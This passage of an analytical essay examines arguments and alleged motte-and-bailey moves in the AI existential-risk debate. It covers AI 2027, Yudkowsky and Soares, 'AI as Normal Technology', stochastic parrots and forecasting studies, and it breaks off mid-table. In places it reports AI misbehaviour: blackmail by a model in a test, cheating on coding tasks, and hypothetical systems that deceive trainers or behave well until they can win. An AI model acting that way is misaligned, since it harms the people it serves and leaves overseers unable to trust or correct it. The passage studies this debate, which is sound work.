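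A third charge concerns the argument itself. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, published a list of weaknesses in the case for existential risk before most of these disputes began. As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out, the case has roughly three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
2. If they are, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
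3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace worries that "goal-directed" may change its meaning between the first step and the second. The usual reasons for step 1 are that goal-directed systems are useful and that training may produce them. These reasons may support only a loose sense of the term, in which a system tends to bring something about in ordinary circumstances. Step 2 works best for a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes its goal and so has a reason to seize any resource that might help, however mundane the goal. A system that reliably tidies your house by following a huge number of simple rules has no such reason.

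Shackel would call this an Equivocating Fulcrum. It is a flaw in an argument, so a critic can point it out without catching anyone retreating. Grace doesn't think it necessarily defeats the argument. She grants that humans, though far from perfect maximisers, are "already" enough like them to be alarming, and that there are some incentives to build systems closer to the dangerous end. She also notes incentives against it, because a system that pursues its goal in destructive ways is a bad product. She argues that someone has to show how strong the pressure is and how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. People who skip this have an incomplete argument, not an evasive one, and have established less than they think.

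### One sentence, many estimates

The 2023 extinction statement looks like an ideal motte, and MIRI quotes it in support of its own far stronger view. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) gives the full text, which names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the companies building the most advanced systems.

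The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains why the statement is so short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. It says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the aim was to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take these risks seriously. A sentence that people with very different estimates of the risk can all sign makes sense for that purpose.

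The same choice limits what the signatures show. Suppose every expert who puts the chance of extinction above 1% would sign. Then a thousand signatures would show that a thousand experts put it above 1%, but not how many of them put it above 50%. Anyone who cites the list as support for a doom claim makes the crude inference that Shackel called "Motte, therefore Bailey".

The signatories themselves did not use a motte-and-bailey. Those with low estimates of the risk never made a doom claim, and those with high estimates usually state them openly. The modest claim was also exactly what most of them wanted the public to accept, so it wasn't a motte.

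The press release deserves more criticism. Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is a claim about the size of the risk, while the statement is about priorities. A government might reasonably give equal priority to a smaller, neglected risk, so a signatory could accept the statement and reject the headline. Still, the Center published both on the same page, and an exaggerated headline isn't a retreat to a weaker claim. The wording that spread was mostly the statement's own. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, mention a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the statement's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI".

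### "AI 2027": forecast or scenario?

*AI 2027* is a harder case because its title contains a date. In the story, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, then improve themselves until they far surpass humans at every cognitive task about a year later. After signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow down. Humans survive if the committee slows down, but racing on leads to the ending with the biological weapons, in 2030.

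The charge against AI 2027 would be that its authors want people to believe superintelligence is coming in 2027, but say it was only a scenario when someone objects. Critics have complained about its presentation. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54* calls it "speculative fiction" that is "dressed up as rigorous analysis". Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thought it inexcusable that "a team that styles itself as forecasters" had ignored AI's long history of missed deadlines, such as the driverless cars promised for 2017.

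Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) open *AI 2027* with "We predict", but the prediction is that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade. On timing, they call it only "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the 2020s. In their first footnote, quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, they warn that their median date for AGI is later than the story's and that the story shows "something like our mode".

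The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, which has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median falls in 2030. Both figures accurately describe the same forecast, but a headline writer will use them very differently.

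In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, complained about headlines like one in the magazine Inc that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although in the scenario the killing happens in 2030. The team wrote that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, and their earlier forecasts support this. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began writing, and he explained in a comment that it changed too late for them to rewrite the story.

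The hedge was there from the start, so pointing to it later isn't a retreat. Lifland also accepts that *AI 2027* makes predictions. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, he calls it a "predictive scenario" and says the team tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as misalignment and government involvement. They had to invent the details, and he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story.

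The team has also revised its dates in public. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to December 2030, and Lifland's to January 2035. They then reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The fourth condition allows this kind of honest revision, in which people revise in both directions and publish their reasons.

*AI 2027* is therefore not a motte-and-bailey, but the title was a mistake if the authors wanted readers to come away with the median. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped make people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people learned that AGI "could happen quickly". He also said the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident, but the title still gives a single date.

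The complaint about rigour also has some force. The website pairs the story with numerical forecasts, so a reader could easily assume that the forecasts produced the story. Lifland says this is broadly true of the computing power forecasts, but that the forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how fast it would then improve came later and were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the team changed little. Lifland also credits a critic who writes as titotal with finding problems that led the team to adjust its model, though he rejects titotal's view that this sort of forecasting has little value.

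Nesov's distinction matters here too. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources, and he says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they published. Anyone who knows only the story's darker ending would probably think the authors were more confident of extinction. Lifland gave his own estimate as soon as the interviewer asked, instead of defending the more extreme claim as a bailey.

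### The bold claim in the open

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want by looking at what its makers trained it to do, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. They consider a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Once such an AI is more powerful than we are, they say, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. They also argue that engineers will get only one try, because they can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill us, and those ideas then have to work on a system strong enough to do so.

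A motte-and-bailey requires a retreat to a more defensible claim, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains none. The "if" in the title is not a retreat, because the disputed claim is itself that if anyone builds superintelligence, it would kill everyone. A critic has to show that this claim is false or unsupported.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, tried to do that. They have an obvious interest in the answer, as their first sentence acknowledges: "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They object that the book uses parables in place of evidence. By their count, the chapter that explains why AI will have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and it includes effectively no empirical research.

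Barnett and colleagues found the closest thing to evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviours look human rather than alien.

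This is a good reply to the word "alien", but it isn't very comforting. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would also be likely to cause a disaster, probably for selfish reasons. Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour is rare in both AI systems and people. That offers some reassurance if many systems can restrain one another, but much less if a single system ends up in charge.

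The more serious charge from Barnett and colleagues is that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory unfalsifiable. The book treats friendly behaviour as weak evidence about an AI's goals, since developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of a plot. However, we trust the coworker because we have long experience with coworkers, and nobody has any experience with superintelligence.

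It can be reasonable to count misbehaviour as strong evidence of an AI's goals and friendliness as weak evidence. Suppose an AI with bad goals would misbehave in 2 tests out of 100, and an AI with good goals in 1 out of 1,000. One instance of misbehaviour is then 20 times as likely from the bad AI. One friendly response is only weak evidence, because it is almost equally likely from either (0.98 against 0.999). If the tests are independent, though, about 156 friendly responses cancel out one bad one. With these numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares could discount any single friendly conversation, but to discount millions of them they would have to argue that the conversations aren't independent, because a system hiding its goals would behave well in all of them.

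Some commenters on the Forum defend the lack of experiments. One points out that certain dangers might not appear until systems are very capable, and argues that if a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, there is reason to worry that a superhuman AI would too, even if current models can't. The commenter is right that a logical argument is a kind of evidence, but an argument that something could happen supports the modest claim, that an AI could deceive its trainers, much better than the bold claim that everyone dies. To get from the first claim to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares need reasons to think that deception is the normal result of training.

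Their main reason is the comparison with evolution, and the criticism is strongest here. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network to improve its outputs. Barnett and colleagues note that natural selection can act only on genes, which hold very little of what ends up in a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think gradient descent is more like the way a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in that case "you do get what you train for". The comparison with learning is also imperfect, since people also rebel against the culture they were raised in. But it shows that evolution is only one of the available analogies, and "vanishingly unlikely" is too confident a conclusion to draw from an analogy.

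Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be only one try. They expect many systems to be neither helpless nor able to conquer the world, much like Microsoft today, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't wipe out humanity. They also think engineers will be able to watch AI systems of intermediate power, find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This assumes that the intermediate systems will reveal the problems that matter. If a system behaves well only until it can win, weaker versions may pass their tests and engineers may draw the wrong conclusion. One real crux is whether dangerous goals become visible before they become unstoppable, and each new generation of models can provide evidence about this.

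Barnett and colleagues say in the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares have always declared their theories compatible with whatever new evidence turned up. If that is true, Yudkowsky and Soares are using what Boudry calls an immunizing strategy. But like many motte-and-bailey charges, this one describes a sequence of events without documenting it. Barnett and colleagues don't quote an old prediction next to a later reinterpretation of it, and they allow that the old claims may simply have been vague.

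### How likely is likely enough?

People in AI safety have a good answer to Barnett's original charge. They can say that the modest claim justifies their proposals without the bold one, just as people buy smoke alarms without thinking their house will probably burn down.

Whether this works depends on the proposal. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a policy, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the policy removes, and *c* what the policy costs. The policy prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *r*, so it is worth having when

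*p* > *c* / (*L* × *r*).

Suppose the loss is 100 and a policy removes half the risk. If the policy costs 1, as a rule requiring safety tests might, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(100 × 0.5), or 2%. If it costs 20, as a global ban on advanced AI might, *p* has to be above 40%. The commenter who thought 5% reasonable therefore has good grounds to support the tests, but not yet the ban. Hubinger's figure of just over 10% gives the same result, while Hinton's range of 10% to 50% includes values on both sides of the ban's threshold.

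"AI could be dangerous" doesn't justify even the tests, because it would be true if the risk were one in a thousand. The defence needs the next stronger claim, that catastrophe has a non-negligible probability, and someone has to argue for a figure. The 2023 statement has the same limitation, because calling the reduction of extinction risk a priority implies that it is worth some expense, but not how much.

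A motte-and-bailey can therefore appear in a policy debate even when nobody mentions doom. A campaigner for a ban might be told that catastrophe is unlikely and answer that even a 5% risk of losing everything is intolerable. If the campaigner then goes back to demanding the ban, they have replaced the claim the ban required with a more modest one. Yudkowsky and Soares can't be accused of this, because their estimate is far above 40%, and if it is right, the ban follows.

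The thresholds also depend on values. Someone who counts future generations might set the loss at 1,000 instead of 100. The ban's threshold then falls from 40% to 4%, so the campaigner's 5% estimate is enough to justify it, provided the ban wouldn't also deprive those generations of something valuable. Critics who reject such a large loss should object to the valuation, since the campaigner's probability may be modest.

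A ban might also remove more of the risk than tests would. If it removed 90%, it would be better than doing nothing whenever *p* was above about 22%. But the alternative to a ban is usually a cheaper policy. Compared with tests that remove 50%, the ban costs 19 more and removes another 40% of the risk, so it is better only when *p* is above 19/(100 × 0.4), or 47.5%. At 30%, the tests are worth 14 after costs and the ban only 7.

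Those figures assume that tests work, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny when they say we get only one try. If tests on weak systems removed just 5% of the risk, the ban would be better than testing whenever *p* was above about 22%. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 30% could then disagree about the ban solely because one of them, like Barnett and colleagues, expects engineers to find and fix the problems in time.

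## Charges against dismissals of AI risk, 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as rival forecasts. The title *AI 2027* suggested more confidence in that date than its authors had, and "normal" sounded to some people like a promise that little would happen.

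Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control rather than something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can change almost everything. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat AI. They predict that large economic and social effects will take decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations need longer still to change how they work. They also think that staying in control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

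Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss AI risk only in part. They worry about terrorists and hackers misusing AI, but they call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems themselves work against people, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

### Is "normal" a motte?

Critics disliked the word "normal" for different reasons. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than the comparison with electricity suggests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argued that gradual impacts don't make AI continuous with past technologies, since a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend work they like, praised the phrase as a potential catchphrase but predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

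In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and noted that AI companions had taken most observers by surprise. They said that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that title wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against. They restated their core thesis that there is a long causal chain between a new AI capability and its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. They called this "a very weak claim" and said that many readers find it almost tautological.

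Neither Alexander's group nor *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this a motte-and-bailey, so the charge here is a reconstruction. The motte would be that AI affects society only when people deploy it. The bailey would be that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible and that AI will be fairly easy to control.

Both camps could accept the motte, that harm comes from deployment. Kokotajlo could accept it because in *AI 2027* a company deploys its AI inside its own laboratory, where few of the usual delays apply. He would reject the guide's claim that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and that an AI therefore can't overcome them by improving its own design, and this claim is far from tautological.

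The charge fails, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor kept making the bold claims alongside the modest one. In the same guide they repeat that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also don't act like people protecting a doctrine. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they told new converts that they might have misunderstood the essay, which predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly.

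They do overcount their supporters when they write that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to the normal technology thesis. A hospital manager who has waited ten years for new software to reach the wards may well share that understanding but have no opinion about superintelligence. As with Alexander's singularitarians, agreement on something nearly certain adds almost nothing to the case for the bold claim.

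The charge of equivocation is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is smarter than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. For example, a grandmaster with a chess program can always play the program's moves, so the pair is at least as good as the program even if the grandmaster contributes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the program. But then the pair's performance is not evidence that the human will stay in charge.

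### What Alexander disputed

Alexander and his colleagues attacked the bold claims directly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed six theses about the speed of adoption, the limits on AI progress, the possibility of superintelligence, the adequacy of control without alignment, and two reasons for giving catastrophic risk a low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as scoring criminals' risk of reoffending, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander and his colleagues answered that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for detecting sepsis, they wrote, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor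 cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of doctors' other use of AI was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes.

Both figures could be right, since "clinical decisions" covers more than diagnosis and the surveys may have reached different doctors. A more useful figure would be how often doctors changed a treatment because of something an AI wrote. But the AI Futures Project cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, and AI companies can use AI for AI research whether or not hospitals allow it.

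Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and research could tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already going to either hit or miss, and better measurements could show which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how the future will unfold. Alexander and his colleagues reply that the two cases differ only in degree. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and unknown facts, such as China's plans for Taiwan, could also determine whether one happens.

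Alexander's side is right that uncertainty doesn't make a risk smaller. If there is a 50% chance that the risk from misaligned AI is zero and a 50% chance that it is 10%, the overall risk is 5%, and a government should take it as seriously as any other 5% risk of the same disaster. The uncertainty does make research especially valuable, because finding out whether the risk is zero or 10% would change the best policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy.

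Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. He had been surprised that they barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They explained that they don't expect it to produce superintelligence, since the obstacles are external. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. That makes it close to a crux, though they say it isn't one for them. The two groups get on well, and Alexander and his colleagues call their opponents "maybe 75% allies".

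In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor separated two of their arguments that readers often confuse. The journalist Derek Thompson had written that the evidence largely fitted the "normal" view of the economy, since growth was average and US unemployment was under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Low unemployment is therefore no evidence that AI is safe from misuse, and anyone who cites it that way is making an inference, "Motte, therefore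 Bailey", that Kapoor and Narayanan don't make themselves.

### Stochastic parrots

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others, makes two kinds of claim. One is about the harms of building large language models, including the energy training uses, the prejudices in huge sets of internet text, and the effects on marginalised people. The other is that a language model stitches together pieces of language "without any reference to meaning". The claims are independent, because a model that understood every word would still use electricity and could still learn prejudice from its training data.

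The argument about meaning comes from an earlier paper that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey and are always about something outside language. The argument then runs:

1. To learn meaning, a system has to connect expressions with communicative intents.
2. A language model learns only from expressions.
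3. Expressions alone don't contain communicative intents.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two islands. It might learn which signals tend to follow which, but they think it could never help anyone build a coconut catapult.

The blogger SE Gyges makes two main objections in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*. The first is that the conclusion follows from the definition of meaning. On other theories, meaning is at least partly how people use words, and text contains a lot of information about that. The second is that premise 2 is out of date. Companies have trained the leading models on images as well as text since at least GPT-4, and now also train them on the results of running code. Bender and Koller granted that a system shown whether programs pass their tests might partly learn what the programming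 language Java means. By that standard, Gyges argues, today's models have access to meaning.

The second objection decisively rules out applying the argument to current systems. The first is less decisive, because a definition isn't wrong just because there are others. But it does show that we can infer little from Bender and Koller's conclusion about what the systems can do. Some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, whether or not we call that understanding.

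Gyges comes close to a motte-and-bailey charge without using the term. Gyges says that if the argument covers only systems that learn by predicting text, it doesn't apply to the leading models, and that people who apply it to those models go beyond its premises. The motte would be the claim about text-predicting systems, and the bailey would be that language models are useless. But Gyges accuses "the argument's defenders" in general and doesn't quote any of them switching between the two claims.

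In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explains that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was meant to make vivid that language models handle only the form of language. She now thinks the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. She grants that the phrase is problematic, especially because few people know what "stochastic" means (random, but following a probability distribution). She also dislikes how people turned it into an insult, first against AI and then against each other. She says that she and her co-authors felt they were on "thin ice" in 2020, when developers mostly used language models as components of transcription or translation systems, but that the problem has grown since then because many people now go to these systems for information.

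Bender still holds that language models have only the form of language, so none of this is a retreat. She also makes a bolder claim. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

"By chance" could mean that a model trained to predict the next word isn't trained to be accurate, so its accuracy is a by-product. That is a defensible description of how developers first train these models. It could also mean that the model's correct answers are luck, which is false. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing gets 25 right on average and very rarely more than 40. A model that gets 75 right every time isn't lucky, whatever its designers trained it to do. A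 person who copied answers from a good encyclopedia without understanding them would also be mostly right.

Gyges also argues that the phrase makes AI ethics less effective, because many harms happen only when the technology works. Students can cheat with a chatbot because it can write a passable essay, and the Chinese government uses models in minority languages to extend its surveillance. Anyone who says the systems can't work will find it hard to warn people about these harms. This is a good point about some harms but not others, since a machine that writes fluent nonsense can still deceive people, and the workers who filter its output suffer whether or not it understands anything.

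### A fairy tale that does harm

Other sceptics say that superintelligence is a fantasy but that chasing it is dangerous. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that simply scaling up language models won't do it. He also argues that people who believe they are in a race to decide humanity's fate will care less about the damage they do along the way.

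Newport's example is a series of hacking attacks on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He says OpenAI gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them with poor containment, because it wanted to do well on a hacking test that it considered a step towards superintelligence. He thinks OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have contributed, but puts more of the blame on its beliefs. He wants governments or others to intervene.

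The two halves of this view are consistent, because people pursuing something that doesn't exist can still harm others. Newport objects to what the belief makes developers do, whereas the distraction argument is about where it directs the public's attention. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking makes a similar pair of claims but identifies a different harm. It calls the promises of imminent superintelligence outlandish and says that the whole cycle of overinvestment in AI depends on them.

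If Newport has a bailey, it is in his title, since a fairy tale is something that doesn't happen. His text says only that "we don't even know" whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that they are many innovations away if they are. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they are possible and, if so, a one in three chance that the innovations arrive by 2040. The chance of superintelligence by 2040 is then 20%. If superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, the risk of catastrophe is 6%. Newport's text is consistent with these numbers, but hardly anyone would call a 6% risk of catastrophe a fairy tale.

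A reader of Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence* had pressed him on the same ambiguity. The reader, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, asked him to say so loudly if he thinks superintelligence is impossible, like time travel. If he thinks only that it isn't imminent, the reader saw no reason to stop discussing it. Neither this reader nor the people who commented on the fairy-tale post accused Newport of a motte-and-bailey, and the accusation would fail because he published the bold title and the hedged text together. The Center for AI Safety did the same with its headline about nuclear war, and both deserve the same mild criticism.

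The larger problem is that Newport moves from "these companies can't build superintelligence" to a near future of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which follows only if catastrophe requires superintelligence. One of his readers replied that swarms of ordinary agents could exploit flaws in banking and communications systems faster than people could fix them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* presents AI that helps people design and make dangerous pathogens as the most concrete example. Such an AI wouldn't need goals of its own and could be well short of superintelligent.

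### Abundance and replacement

In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov uses the words "motte" and "bailey" about people who want superintelligence for its own sake but talk about abundance. He calls them successionists and suggests that they find some risk of human extinction acceptable and irrelevant.

He doesn't name a successionist, so nobody can check whether one has done this. The behaviour he describes also isn't a motte-and-bailey yet. A successionist who only talks about abundance is dishonestly concealing a bold view, but hasn't retreated from it. It would become a motte-and-bailey if the successionist told a friendly audience that machines should inherit the world, told a hostile one that they had only meant cheap energy and better medicine, and then went back to the first claim.

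Many people who promise abundance also sincerely want it. One way to tell is to ask how much risk they would accept. Suppose someone values abundance for humans at 10 and the loss of humanity at 100, both compared with not building superintelligence at all. If *p* is the chance that it destroys humanity, they should want to build it only when

10(1 − *p*) > 100*p*, so when *p* < 1/11, or about 9%.

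Someone who would still go ahead at 50% must either value abundance at least as much as humanity's survival or have another reason. In Nesov's idea of a good future, humans have the resources and freedom to become more capable themselves, with no fixed limit on how much they matter. He contrasts this with a future where AIs let people grow only into "purely ornamental roles". Both futures could be abundant, so a second question for anyone who promises abundance is which of them they mean.

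### What better AI has refuted

By December 2026 AI systems could do much that sceptics had ruled out. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which refutes the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already written. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the leading models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision". But even in a May 2026 post criticising Google for exaggerating what its agents had done, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

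Newport's claim that superintelligence is many innovations away is less plausible than it was, though it has not been refuted. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope that Silicon Valley has repeated since the 1960s, but an idea's age is a poor argument against it, and parts of this one are now ordinary practice. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. Newport can still answer that writing code for a known design is easier than inventing a new one.

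Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions are "already being falsified", but its evidence shows only that the forecasting prediction was in danger of failing. It reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and might catch up by mid-2027.

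The evidence on persuasion is stronger, but it still doesn't test the exact claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, when it could personalise its arguments, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in the original essay that tests in which people give up nothing, or something small such as a £20 bonus donated to charity, don't necessarily show that AI can talk people into something dangerous. Because they made that qualification in advance, relying on it now wouldn't be a retreat. But it makes their prediction hard to test, since no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade volunteers to harm themselves.

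The claim that adoption is slow never depended on AI staying weak, so better AI hasn't refuted it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey leaves out use by businesses and probably misses the heaviest users. The figures are also old, but Thompson found that the economy still looked ordinary in 2026. Adoption inside the AI companies has been much faster, as Alexander and his colleagues expected. Each side can therefore point to evidence from the part of the world it was writing about, and they disagree about which part matters more for catastrophic risk.

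It also hasn't refuted claims about who bears the harm. Gyges thinks the argument about meaning has failed in every possible way, but believes the growth of AI has made the 2021 paper's ethical concerns more urgent. A model that can prove theorems may still rank a woman's CV below a man's, and developers will find out only by testing it on CVs.

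## Studies of the causes of disagreement, 2024 to 2026

If people disagree about AI risk because some of them are wrong, as mistake theory holds, shared evidence and long discussion should bring their estimates closer. Conflict theory attributes the disagreement to clashing interests, such as who employs people and what they stand to lose. A good argument doesn't change those interests, so discussion should have little effect.

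A failed discussion is weak evidence of a clash of interests, because honest people with nothing at stake can also fail to agree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that if rational people have the same priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be identical. But the paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the theorem doesn't apply without it.

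Suppose Carol starts with a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and Dan starts with 25%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Carol's odds go from 1:999 to 2:999, or about 0.2%. Dan's go from 1:3 to 2:3, or 40%. The gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40, even though both reasoned correctly and neither has anything to gain.

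Different values can also cause disagreement, since two people who agree on every probability may want different laws. Agreeing on the facts doesn't necessarily end a conflict either. In Nisan's example, Ann and Ben both know what every outcome is worth but still can't agree on one.

### Two months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, first tried to get the two sides to persuade each other. It ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants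 had incentives to share their best arguments.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is clearly an error. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of this bias, because someone who thinks the danger comes only from much more powerful systems should make extreme forecasts only about the long run.

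Alexander offered a simpler explanation, that many participants had barely met the arguments before and were busy with a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many of them AI safety researchers. They read, made forecasts, argued on a forum and held video calls in opposing pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant 31. In March 2024 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published these median answers:

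| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
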